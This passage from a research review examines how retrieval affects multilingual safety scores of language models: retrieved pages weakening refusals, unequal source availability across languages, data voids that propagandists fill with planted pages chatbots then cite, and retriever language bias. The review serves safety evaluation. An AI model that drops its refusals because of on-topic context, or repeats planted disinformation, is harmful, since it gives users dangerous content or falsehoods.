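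On-topic text that lacks the answer also seems to increase harm in some models but not in others. In RAG-Safety-Bench, such documents clearly raised judged harm for Qwen-2.5-7B and slightly raised it for Phi-4-14B, while rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed near or fell below their no-document levels. Qwen's responses sometimes stated that the documents lacked the answer and then gave one based on its training.

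Three models appear in both RAG-Safety-Bench and AgentREVEAL, and the results agree fairly well. Opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.93 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by only 0.17, and did not raise Gemma-3-12B's. The average effect was larger in AgentREVEAL, possibly because the tasks differed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked only for information found in Wikipedia and told the models not to use anything else. HarmBench also includes requests for threats and disinformation, which a model can write without looking anything up.

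Nawal and colleagues tested this explanation more directly on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using requests for which an opposing page had raised the harm score. They scored the pages themselves as if they were answers. The pages averaged 2.35 for the 7B model and 1.93 for the 14B model, while the models' own answers averaged 4.15 and 4.29. Most of the harmful material therefore seems to have come from the models.

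They also estimated the probability that an answer would begin with a typical refusal word. For Qwen2.5-14B, this fell from 92% without a page to 30% with an opposing page. When GPT-4o replaced the harmful terms on that page with neutral ones but kept the warnings, the probability rose back to 81%. With an off-topic page, it was 79%.

This is the best evidence that on-topic wording can weaken refusals, though it comes from two closely related models. The list of refusal words includes "I" and "As", which can also begin a compliant answer. The sample size is also unclear, because the paper reports 50 affected requests per model for this test but elsewhere reports only 26 and 28 in the pools that supplied them.

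### How far the results apply to newer models

Most models in these studies are small by current standards, and all the commercial ones are old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have breached the providers' terms of service. Nawal and colleagues tested six closed models with opposing pages, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Harm scores rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for the two Gemini models.

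Those averages leave out requests for copyrighted text, on which four of the six models scored between 1.75 and 3.38 points lower with the page than without it. Nawal and colleagues excluded these requests because the opposing pages usually discussed copyright enforcement rather than the requested work. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means the effect on a closed model can change direction with the type of request.

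Retrieval may also affect larger models less. Yu and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma 3 with and without access to Wikipedia. On XSTest, access lowered the refusal rate by 31 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model but by only 6 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. On SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful web tasks, the drop shrank from 58 to 21 points. They emphasise that some gap remained at every size.

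None of this shows how strongly retrieved documents affect the refusals of a current commercial model. An evaluator needs to measure that effect on the model under test to separate it from a language gap, because estimates from Qwen2.5 or GPT-4 could be several times too large or too small.

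## Which documents exist in each language

In the English experiments, researchers mostly chose which documents the model would read. But a live search can only return pages that exist. Source availability is whether the searched collection contains a document in a given language that answers the request. It affects a safety score before the search ranks any documents.

### How much text each language has

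Nawal and colleagues grouped their languages using mC4, a web collection that Xue and colleagues released in 2021. It contains about 2,733 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, 24 billion of Hindi, 1.0 billion of Swahili and 0.09 billion of Igbo. English therefore has about 114 times as much text as Hindi, 2,700 times as much as Swahili and 30,000 times as much as Igbo.

These totals are only a rough guide to whether a page on a particular subject exists. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues note in *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023) that some European languages have more legal text, while African languages have more news. Huang, Mo and colleagues add in *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) that specialised collections, such as medical and financial text, are scarce outside English. A Swahili search might therefore work reasonably well for a question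 about an election but badly for one about a drug interaction.

### Where the answers are

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured availability more directly in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*. They took 2,827 questions from MKQA, a benchmark of English questions that professionals translated into other languages. Each question has one or more "gold" pages, the Wikipedia pages recorded as containing its answer. Park and colleagues followed Wikipedia's links between languages to see which gold pages also existed in other editions. They counted each question once for each of 13 query languages, giving 36,751 cases.

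| Wikipedia edition | Passages in the collection (millions) | Cases with a gold page in that edition |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 25 | 73.29% |
| Japanese | 27 | 1.40% |
| German | 14 | 1.18% |
| Korean | 1.6 | 0.83% |
| Chinese | 11 | 0.78% |
| Arabic | 3.3 | 0.58% |
| Thai | 3.7 | 0.51% |

Much of this gap probably comes from how the benchmark was built. Every gold page started as an English page, so a Japanese article that answers the question doesn't count unless Wikipedia links it to that English page. The amount of text can't explain the gap by itself, because the Japanese collection has more passages than the English one, though shorter ones, and still has hardly any gold pages.

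Park and colleagues acknowledge that a figure near 1% doesn't mean the other 99% of questions are unanswerable. With retrieval, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 30.6 to 45.6 in Arabic and from 27.5 to 42.3 in Korean. The score is the share of three-character sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. But the system could also search English pages, so the gains don't show that the Arabic and Korean editions contained the answers.

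Park and colleagues state that all 13 versions of a question share the same gold pages. Every count should then be a multiple of 13, but none of the seven counts behind the table is. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, though the evidence for these questions is clearly concentrated in English.

Many multilingual safety tests translate their requests from English, so their supporting documents are probably concentrated in English. A test written by Swahili speakers about local matters might show a smaller gap, or even a reversed one.

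Park and colleagues looked for such a reversal in questions tied to one region. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each question with the language of the place it concerned, so a question about Hong Kong's return to China was labelled Chinese. The share of these questions with a gold page in the local edition ranged from 6.67% for Chinese to 25% for Russian. They report that, for several languages, about 20% of the questions had gold pages *only* in the local edition, where an English search would miss them.

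Some local knowledge probably exists only in the local language, but these figures are weak evidence of it. If every gold page started as an English page, almost none should exist only in another edition. An appendix to the same paper divides the questions with gold pages into "only English" and "both", with no group for questions that have only local-language pages. The samples also look small, since all eight percentages match fractions with small denominators, such as 3 out of 14 for Arabic and 5 out of 23 for French.

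### How missing documents change the harm rate

Suppose a retriever finds every relevant document that exists. Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests for which the collection has a document with the answer. Let $h_1$ be the model's harm rate when it has such a document and $h_0$ its harm rate when it doesn't. The overall harm rate is

$$H = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_0.$$

If the model behaves identically in English and in another language $\ell$, the two harm rates still differ by

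$$H_{en} - H_{\ell} = (a_{en} - a_{\ell})(h_1 - h_0).$$

In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate in English is 41.3% with oracle documents ($h_1$) and 4.3% with on-topic documents ($h_0$). If the model behaved the same way in Igbo, and answering documents existed for 80% of the requests in English and 10% in Igbo, its harm rate would be 33.9% in English and 8.0% in Igbo. The model would look about four times as safe in Igbo because fewer of the requests had answering documents in that language.

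With misinformation, the sign changes. Here $a$ is the share of questions for which a reliable document exists, and the model is *more* likely to repeat a false claim without one. If it repeats false claims 2% of the time with a reliable document and 20% of the time without one, the same availability figures give 5.6% in English and 18.2% in Igbo. (These two rates are invented for the example.)

A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of request would report about 20% harm in English and 13% in Igbo. Igbo would seem safer overall, even though its speakers received three times as much misinformation. Evaluators would notice this only if they reported the two kinds of harm separately.

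Availability also depends on which languages the system searches. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that searching only in the user's language can be of little use, or even harmful, for low-resource languages because the relevant information is often in other languages. Searching several languages at once brings visible gains. Adding English pages to an Igbo search would probably improve the answers to ordinary questions, but also increase the harmful answers to dangerous ones. The harm rate could then rise even though the language model had not changed.

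*Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in Telugu and Bengali, answering without retrieval was often nearly the best option. Missing documents may be one reason, but a poor retriever or a model that handles Telugu text badly would produce the same result.

In their main experiment, Nawal and colleagues supply each request with its page, so $a$ equals 1 in every language and missing documents can't explain the differences they found. However, their Igbo pages are translations, and some may have no equivalent on the real web.

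### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no reliable sources. Golebiewski and boyd described how propagandists use such gaps in search engines, for example by publishing false accounts of a shooting before reporters have established the facts. That kind of gap may close within days in English but could last much longer in a language with few news organisations.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether data voids explain why chatbots cite Russian propaganda. They focused mainly on the Pravda network, which has about 150 websites according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated the network's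 false claims in 33% of answers. It attributed this to "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with false claims so that chatbots pick them up.

Alyukov and colleagues gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers. 21 answers (5%) supported the disinformation, and 34 (8%) referred to Pravda sites. Four of those 34 used the sites to support a false claim.

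The number of references to Pravda sites depended heavily on the prompt. Five of NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 references, and five prompts that closely matched obscure Pravda stories produced the other 20. Prompts about three widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly when better sources are scarce.

A data void could explain the pattern, but so could the wording of the prompts. The researchers wrote their five narrow prompts to resemble Pravda stories, so a search engine might have ranked those stories highly even if reliable pages had existed. Copilot produced almost all the references, which suggests that its search system also mattered. Alyukov and colleagues explain in a methodological appendix that each chatbot determined whether to search, so some answers may have lacked Pravda links because the chatbot did not search.

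Their criticism of NewsGuard's 33% is stronger. NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or scoring method, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and grouped some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. A Lawfare article attributes some chatbot failures to such efforts.

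Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* by constructing 56 data voids, publishing one page for each, and asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics. Their page appeared in the response in 31% of conditions, and the chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content they cited or used. A single page can therefore be enough to get planted content into a response. But every topic was a data void, so the experiment doesn't show how much less often the page would have appeared if reliable sources had also been available, and it didn't compare languages.

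An audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, compared chatbot answers across languages. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian claim.

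The number of such answers varied little by language, with 12 out of 60 each for Spanish and Italian and nine each for French and German. The sources cited for Spanish and Italian questions were mostly in English. ChatGPT cited the same English article from the Russian broadcaster RT, reposted on an Azerbaijani website, in answer to Italian, Spanish and German prompts. Chatbots that draw on the same English pages in every language will differ less between languages than the supply of local pages would suggest.

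All five languages have plenty of news coverage, so the audit couldn't show what happens where reliable reporting is scarce. It also counted citations, and a chatbot can cite a propaganda site to correct it. It is not yet known whether data voids increase misinformation in Swahili or Igbo. The argument that they would is plausible, but it rests on English experiments and on how search engines work.

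### When the retrieved passages are irrelevant

A retriever usually returns pages even when no good page exists, and the model then has to detect that they don't answer the question. Thakur and colleagues built NoMIRACL to test this in 18 languages. Native speakers read the start of a Wikipedia article in their own language and wrote a question. Retrievers then found up to ten passages in the same language edition, and the native speakers judged whether each was relevant.

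NoMIRACL has 3,814 Yoruba questions with no relevant passage and 782 with at least one. For English, the counts are 656 and 2,589. The size of each Wikipedia edition explains only part of this difference, because French, which has a large edition, also has more than twice as many questions without a relevant passage as with one. A question can also be counted as having no relevant passage because the retrievers missed one, so the counts depend on both source availability and search quality.

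Thakur and colleagues required the models to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", and counted a "yes" as a hallucination when no passage was relevant. GPT-4 hallucinated on 35.5% of the questions without a relevant passage, and the Llama 2 models, Orca-2 and Aya-101 on more than 80%. Across models, the rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. GPT-3.5's rate ranged from 25.2% in Swahili to 95.2% in Bengali.

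Thakur and colleagues suggest that small Wikipedias make the task easier because searching a small collection returns passages less related to the question, which the model can reject more confidently. This explanation can be checked against their results for Mistral-7B, because those also include questions with at least one relevant passage.

| Language | "I don't know" with no relevant passage | "I don't know" with a relevant passage | Difference (points) |
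|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 57.2% | 8.0% | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 85.2% | 57.6% | 27.6 |
| Yoruba | 76.4% | 50.0% | 26.4 |
| Bengali | 36.8% | 20.4% | 16.4 |
| Telugu | 26.0% | 17.6% | 8.4 |

Easier irrelevant passages would raise the first column of figures but not change the second. In Swahili, Mistral-7B also answered "I don't know" to more than half of the questions that had a relevant passage. It seems either to have understood Swahili poorly or to have declined to answer more readily in it. In Telugu, it usually said that the answer was present, whether or not that was true. A weak grasp of a language can therefore produce too many information refusals or too few.

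The instructions mattered too. When Thakur and colleagues repeated the task at the end of the prompt, "I don't know" answers to questions with a relevant passage fell from 57.6% to 22.8% in Swahili and from 8.0% to 5.2% in English. A prompt tuned in English could therefore itself create a language gap. Because Mistral-7B missed so many relevant Swahili passages, giving a model an oracle document in Swahili wouldn't guarantee that the model could use it.

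Later tests of abstention cover fewer languages. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes altered passages from Natural Questions, an English dataset. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) includes a condition with ten irrelevant passages, but only on English and Chinese data. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a search system for historical texts in two languages. The system had to support every claim with a retrieved extract. It declined to answer all ten unanswerable questions, but it also declined 18 of the 40 answerable ones, often because the extracts were too narrow for a broad question.

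Newer models seldom decline to answer when they have no documents. *HealMed* (2026) gave medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, and these were nearly all of its refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These models might decline far more often when a Swahili search returns ten irrelevant passages, but *HealMed* didn't test that. NoMIRACL's results come from models at least two years old.

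## Which languages the retriever ranks first

A document that answers a request affects the model only if the retriever ranks it near the top. A collection may hold millions of passages, while the context often has room for about five, so small differences in score determine what the model reads. Retriever language bias is the tendency to rank documents in some languages above equally relevant documents in others. It can give two users who ask the same question in different languages different documents from the same collection.

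### How retrievers and rerankers score documents

Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, built an open pipeline that several later studies reuse. It first uses an embedding model to turn each document $d$ into a vector $h_d$, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in two widely used retrievers, BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-large). The same model turns each query $q$ into a vector $h_q$ and scores every document by the dot product $h_q^\top h_d$, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Computing the document vectors in advance makes the search fast, but the model never processes the query and a document together.

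The reranker takes the query and one document together as a single input and returns one relevance score, so it can detect that a page about maize prices doesn't answer a question about drying maize. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it scores only the top 50 or so documents from the first step, and the best five typically go to the language model. The reranker can't recover a document that the first step ranks below that cutoff.

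Training should place a Swahili sentence and its English translation at nearly the same point, but the two rarely coincide. As a rough approximation, a document's vector is the sum of its meaning $m_d$ and an offset $v_\ell$ for its language:

$$h_q^\top h_d = h_q^\top m_d + h_q^\top v_\ell.$$

For a given query, the last term is the same for every document in language $\ell$, so it acts as a bonus or penalty for that language. Suppose an English leaflet scores 0.60 for its content and a Swahili page scores 0.68. If English documents get a bonus of 0.10 and Swahili documents get none, the leaflet's total is 0.70 and it ranks first. In a collection with only Swahili documents, the term would add the same amount to every score and leave the ranking unchanged. A retriever can therefore do well on single-language tests and still rank a mixed collection badly.

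Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried subtracting this offset in *SHIFT*. Using 533,000 English passages and their machine translations, they computed the average difference between each language's vectors and the English ones. They then subtracted a scaled version of that difference from the vectors of documents in that language. With English queries, Multilingual-E5-large's average recall (the share of relevant documents in the top 20) across four benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 74.2%, but BGE-M3's rose only from 72.1% to 72.4%. BGE-M3 may have less language bias, or its bias may not be a constant offset.

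In one example, the correct passage existed in 14 languages, and ten of E5's top 14 results for an English query were in English. Only one English passage was correct, so at least nine of those ten were incorrect. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) measures this pattern by removing every correct document from the top 20 results and counting the languages of the rest. If every passage in the collection exists in every language, a surplus of query-language passages among the wrong results is good evidence of bias.

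### A score for language preference

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, measured bias by translating documents and checking whether they rose in the ranking. Their score, MultiLingualRankShift (MLRS), has three steps:

1. Retrieve a ranked list of passages in several languages.
2. Translate the passages that are in other languages into a target language.
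3. Rank the translated passages again and count how far each one rises.

If passage $d$ moves from rank $r_d$ to rank $r'_d$, the score for a query is

$$\text{MLRS}_q = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d \max(r_d - r'_d,\, 0)}{\sum_d (r_d - 1)}.$$

A passage that climbs from ninth to third gains six of a possible eight places. The final score is the average over all queries. Park and Lee used 2,827 MKQA questions, with BGE-M3 as the retriever and three models for the second ranking.

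For Korean queries, the average score was 44.36 when the target language was English and 42.21 when it was Korean. English also scored higher than the query's own language for French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish queries, and the two scored nearly the same for Chinese and Japanese queries. Park and Lee concluded that retrievers favour both high-resource languages and the language of the query.

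Korean's second place behind English may depend on the translation. Park and Lee repeated the test on 100 queries, with GPT-4o-mini as the translator and only the top ten passages. For Korean queries, Korean then scored 47.15 and English 42.59, which reversed their order. They nevertheless describe these results as consistent with the main ones.

MLRS also has a more basic problem, which is that it counts rises and ignores falls. Shuffling a long list at random would therefore produce a score of about 33, not zero. The chance score is even higher if some passages are already in the target language and drop out of the second ranking, because the others then compete for fewer places. If those passages make up a share $s$ of the list and the others end up in random order, the expected score is

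$$100 \times \frac{1+s+s^2}{3}.$$

This formula reproduces much of the published table. In a follow-up paper, Park and different co-authors report which languages BGE-M3 retrieved for each query language. For Korean queries, 23.1% of the top 50 passages were in English and 17.4% in Korean. If the second ranking were random, the formula would give scores of 42.8 for English and 40.1 for Korean, close to the published 44.36 and 42.21. The formula also puts all eight languages in the published order. This match doesn't prove that the second ranking was random, but the scores seem to reflect mainly how many passages in each language the first search returned. That number depends on which documents exist as well as on any language bias in the retriever.

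### Is the English preference a product of the collection?

Park and colleagues argue that earlier researchers mistook the uneven distribution of evidence across languages for a retriever's preference for English. Nearly all the gold pages for these questions are in English, so even an unbiased retriever would return many English pages.

To remove this effect, they propose Debiased Language Preference (DeLP). For every pair of query language $L_q$ and document language $L_d$, they try to predict the raw MLRS score $s(L_q, L_d)$ from seven inputs, which form the vector $\phi$:

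- a constant
- exposure, the share of the top 50 passages for $L_q$ queries that are in $L_d$
- the size of the $L_d$ collection
- the typical length of an $L_d$ passage
- gold availability, the share of $L_q$ queries with a gold page in $L_d$
- a cultural prior, the share of questions about places where people speak $L_d$
- an indicator that equals 1 when $L_q = L_d$ and 0 otherwise

The exposure, size, length, availability and cultural inputs enter as logarithms, so that English's very large values don't dominate. Park and colleagues then fit a ridge regression for each ranking model:

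$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{(L_q,L_d)} \left(s(L_q,L_d) - \phi(L_q,L_d)^\top \beta\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises large coefficients, which keeps the estimates stable when inputs rise and fall together, as these do. DeLP is the part of the score that the regression doesn't predict, plus the average raw score $\mu$ to keep the scale familiar:

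$$\text{DeLP}(L_q,L_d) = s(L_q,L_d) - \phi(L_q,L_d)^\top\hat\beta + \mu.$$

For Korean queries, the regression predicts that English will score 6.67 points above average and Korean 1.17 points below. Subtracting these predicted differences lowers English from 44.36 to 37.69 and raises Korean from 42.21 to 43.38.

| Document language (Korean queries) | Raw score | DeLP | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
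| English | 44.36 | 37.69 | −6.67 |
| Korean | 42.21 | 43.38 | +1.17 |
| Japanese | 38.22 | 43.59 | +5.37 |
| French | 36.84 | 34.90 | −1.94 |
| Spanish | 36.24 | 34.77 | −1.47 |
| Italian | 36.00 | 34.70 | −1.30 |
| Portuguese | 35.71 | 35.65 | −0.06 |
| Chinese | 35.44 | 41.75 | +6.31 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the preference for English largely disappears and that retrievers fundamentally favour documents in the query's language. They are probably right that raw scores exaggerate the English preference, but DeLP is weak evidence for the rest of their conclusion.

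Adjusting for exposure can remove the bias that DeLP is meant to measure. Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of equally relevant English and Korean pages, but 80% of the pages a biased retriever returns are in English. Exposure would be high for English, and the regression would attribute the high English score to exposure.

In practice, exposure seems to have had little effect on the adjustment. Japanese passages make up 10.4% of the results for Korean queries and 2.0% for Italian queries, but DeLP adds about 5.4 points to Japanese in both cases. It also subtracts about 6.7 points from English for every non-English query language. The method therefore comes close to applying a fixed adjustment to each document language. English has by far the most gold pages and also dominates the retrievers' training data, so a fixed subtraction can't separate the effects of the two. Park and colleagues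 attribute the remaining strength of English and Chinese to training data, which would be a bias in the retriever. English makes up 43.9% of BGE-M3's training data and Chinese 20.5%.

Some of the adjusted scores are also hard to believe. French, Italian and Spanish queries score higher with Chinese documents than with documents in their own language, and Korean queries score highest with Japanese documents. The passage-length input may be one cause, because it counts characters. Chinese and Japanese passages have a median of just over 200 characters, compared with 624 for English, but a Chinese character carries much more information than a letter.

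The same-language preference was also present before the adjustment. Averaged over the eight languages, same-language pairs led the other pairs by 7.2 points before the adjustment and by 6.8 points after it. In an ordinary regression, including the same-language indicator would have reduced that lead to zero. Here the ridge penalty kept the indicator's coefficient small, so most of the lead remained, and the size of the remaining lead depends on $\lambda$.

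English still has the highest adjusted score for French, Italian and Spanish queries. For Portuguese queries, the top-ranked language changes from English to Portuguese, but only because the Portuguese same-language score rises by 6.3 points. For the other seven languages, the same-language adjustment is about equal to the language's usual adjustment or up to 1.7 points below it. With a similar adjustment, Portuguese would have stayed below English.

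Park and colleagues tested whether the language of the evidence affects DeLP. They gradually moved the gold answers from Korean to English while keeping the retriever the same. A score unaffected by the language of the evidence should barely have changed. The raw score varied by 10.35 points and DeLP by 9.56, only 7.6% less.

Their results on query translation are more useful. The gold passage was in the top 50 for 15.6% of questions with Korean queries, and for 24.8% after the queries were translated into English. English evidence is easier to find with an English query, which fits their account, but a retriever biased towards the query's language would also produce this result.

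### A collection with equal numbers in both languages

In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) directly controlled which language each source was available in. They took laws and travel advice from United Arab Emirates government websites, where every document exists in both Arabic and English. For each document, they kept one version at random, and they generated questions in a randomly chosen language. Neither language could therefore rank higher just because it had more of the answers.

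The table shows the share of questions for which the top 20 passages included one with the answer, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Retriever and collection | Arabic query, Arabic document | Arabic query, English document | English query, Arabic document | English query, English document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BGE-M3, laws | 92% | 89% | 56% | 86% |
| BGE-M3, travel | 93% | 91% | 79% | 93% |
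| E5, laws | 88% | 51% | 41% | 88% |
| E5, travel | 90% | 55% | 64% | 95% |

E5 ranks documents higher when they are in the language of the query. On the laws, its rate of finding the answer was 42 points higher when the query and document were in the same language than when they were in different ones. The document's language by itself made little difference, with English ahead by 5 points on the laws and behind by 2 on travel.

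BGE-M3 finds English and Arabic documents almost equally often when the query is in Arabic. When the query is in English, it finds English laws 30 points more often than Arabic ones. The most likely explanation is that it favours both English and the query's language. These biases add up for English queries and cancel out for Arabic ones. Averaged over the query languages, BGE-M3 finds English laws 13.5 points more often than Arabic laws, and English travel advice 6 points more often than Arabic travel advice.

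When Amiraz and colleagues restricted the search to the language of the correct document, the success rate was nearly the same for all four combinations of question and document language, so the Arabic laws were not simply harder to find. The retrievers could match an English question to an Arabic law but had trouble ranking Arabic passages against English ones. A language offset would produce this pattern. Taking ten passages from each language improved overall retrieval by about 3–5% for BGE-M3 and about 20% for E5.

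This experiment supports part of each account. Evidence in English inflates the English preference in Wikipedia tests, as Park and colleagues argue, but BGE-M3, the retriever they used, still shows some of that preference when the evidence is balanced. The experiment covers only two collections and one pair of languages, so the size of the bias may be quite different in others.

### Rerankers

In April 2026, Wang, Mo and colleagues studied the reranking stage in 13 languages. Their paper, *All Languages Matter*, is unrelated to the 2023 safety benchmark of the same name. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 passages from a multilingual Wikipedia collection, and a reranker chose the best five. The rerankers favoured English and the query's language. For the BGE reranker, the paper gives the combined share of these languages as more than 70% in one place and around 60% in another.

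The best evidence might have been in those languages, so the shares alone don't show bias. Wang, Mo and colleagues therefore estimated how well the system could have done with a better choice of passages. They grouped the 50 passages by language and generated a separate answer from the top five in each. They scored every answer against the reference and kept the highest score. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, this "oracle" raised the average score by 14.7 points, from 48.9 to 63.6. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 14.6 points.

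They attribute the gap to language bias in the reranker, but the oracle also gets several attempts at each question. If three independent attempts each have a 50% chance of being right, at least one will be right 87.5% of the time, so the oracle would beat a single attempt even with an unbiased reranker. A fairer comparison would divide the 50 passages into random groups of the same sizes and keep the best answer. Only the extra gain from grouping by language would then be evidence about language.

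Wang, Mo and colleagues also trained the rerankers to choose passages that led to good answers in any language. This raised scores by about 1.0 point for the BGE reranker and 1.95 points for the Qwen reranker, closing a small part of the gap. Language bias may account for little of the gap, or the training may have removed only some of the bias.

Their main example of a biased ranking doesn't fit the explanation well either. The question asks in English who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. The German passage with the answer was ranked tenth, below five passages that led the model to name the wrong actress. The reranker misjudged relevance, but it didn't fill the context with English, since those five passages were in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese.

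In the study by Amiraz and colleagues, the retriever often caused more errors than the reranker. On the laws, E5 failed to find the answer for 33% of the questions. When E5 did find the answer, the reranker dropped it from the top five in 13% of cases. An evaluator who examines only the reranker could therefore miss most of the lost documents.

### Measures of language fairness

Ordinary recall can hide language bias, because a system can score well by finding only the relevant documents in the query's language. Jang and colleagues therefore propose Target-Languages Recall, which counts only relevant documents in other languages. On European Parliament speeches, E5's ordinary recall in the top 20 was 30.2% with English queries, but its recall for speeches in other languages was 9.5%.

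The Probability of Equal Expected Rank (PEER) tests whether equally relevant documents in different languages receive similar ranks. *Language Fairness in Multilingual Information Retrieval* (Yang, Jänich and colleagues, 2024) bases it on the p-value of a statistical test that compares document ranks across several languages. A low value is evidence that the ranks depend on language. PEER doesn't require a target for how much of each language the results should contain.

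Wang, Mo and colleagues used a version of PEER that compares only the relevant documents. Training raised the average score from 0.594 to 0.663 for the BGE reranker and from 0.661 to 0.672 for the Qwen reranker. They treat scores closer to 1 as fairer, but the scores are p-values, which would average about 0.5 for an unbiased ranking. Both rerankers averaged above 0.5 before training, so these scores aren't clear evidence of bias.

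PEER also has little power when there are few documents. The questions in this test had about seven relevant passages each, in about three languages. If a query has only two relevant English documents and two relevant Swahili ones, even the most biased order possible, with both English documents above both Swahili ones, has a p-value of about 0.12 under the usual approximation, which isn't significant. PEER can't compare the two languages at all if no relevant Swahili document exists.

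Another measure, Attention Weighted Ranked Fairness, concerns how much visibility documents in each language get near the top of the ranking. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) argues instead for fairness between queries, where users should find the same information whichever language they ask in. This kind of fairness comes closest to what a multilingual safety test needs, because the test changes the language of the request and should keep the available information the same.

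### Low-resource languages

The DeLP table covers English, Korean, Chinese, French, Japanese, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Korean has far more text online than Igbo or Lao, though Park and Lee call it low-resource. Wang, Mo and colleagues list low-resource languages among the cases that need further work.

Park and colleagues report that only 3.1% of the top 50 passages for Thai queries were in Thai, while 32.4% were in English. For Japanese queries, 22.6% were in Japanese and 24.6% in English. This difference may be partly because the Thai collection is much smaller than the Japanese one. But the Korean collection is even smaller than the Thai one, and 17.4% of the passages for Korean queries were in Korean, so BGE-M3 may also handle Thai worse than Korean.

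*What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) compared embedding retrievers with BM25, both on original documents, including some in Swahili and Tagalog, and on English translations. The embedding models had their largest advantage for low-resource languages and for pairs of languages with different scripts, although high-resource languages still had the best results overall. This is encouraging for finding Swahili pages, but all the queries in the dataset with Swahili and Tagalog were in English, so those results don't show what a retriever returns when someone asks in Swahili.

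The bias could be larger for Swahili queries, because the retriever was trained on little Swahili. The lack of training could instead lead it to match names and loanwords and return irrelevant pages in several languages, without favoring any of them.

### Effects on a harm score

None of these retrieval studies used harmful requests, so the effects on a harm score are an inference. As before, $a$ is the share of requests with an answering document in the collection, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ are the harm rates with and without one in the context. Let $r$ be the probability that the search puts an existing document into the context. The harm rate is then

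$$H = a\,r\,h_1 + (1 - a\,r)\,h_0.$$

The retriever's language bias changes $r$. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request in Swahili and the only page with the answer is in English. A retriever that favours English is more likely to find that page, which would raise the harm rate in Swahili and bring it closer to the English rate. If the retriever instead favours the query's language, it would fill the context with Swahili pages that don't contain the answer, which would lower the harm rate and make the model look safer in Swahili.

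The choice of retriever could create or remove such a gap. This example assumes that every answering document is in English and that the retrieval rates for dangerous requests match those for the laws. It also assumes that, in both Arabic and English, the model behaves like Llama-3.1-8B in RAG-Safety-Bench, with harm rates of 41.3% when given the answer and 4.3% when given on-topic pages.

| Retriever | $r$, English request | $r$, Arabic request | Harm rate, English | Harm rate, Arabic |
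|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| E5 | 88% | 51% | 36.9% | 23.2% |
| BGE-M3 | 86% | 89% | 36.1% | 37.2% |

The model would seem much safer in Arabic with E5 as the retriever, but this gap would disappear with BGE-M3, even though the model and the collection are the same. The real difference might be smaller or larger, because questions about laws are unlike dangerous requests and the reranker would drop some of the documents.

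The effects reverse if the dangerous page is in the user's own language. A preference for the query's language would then help the search find the page, and a preference for English would make it harder to find.

Retrieving a good document lowers the harm rate for misinformation, whereas it raises the rate for dangerous requests. If reliable reporting exists only in English, a retriever that favours English would protect a Swahili user, while one that favours Swahili could return a page planted in a data void. The same retriever could therefore make a model look safer on dangerous requests and less safe on misinformation.

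The retriever's language bias depends on the language of the search query, which can differ from the language of the request. An assistant that translates a Swahili request into English before searching would get roughly the same results as it would for an English request. If it translates only some requests, the retriever's bias will affect just part of the Swahili score.

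## How the request language changes the decision to search

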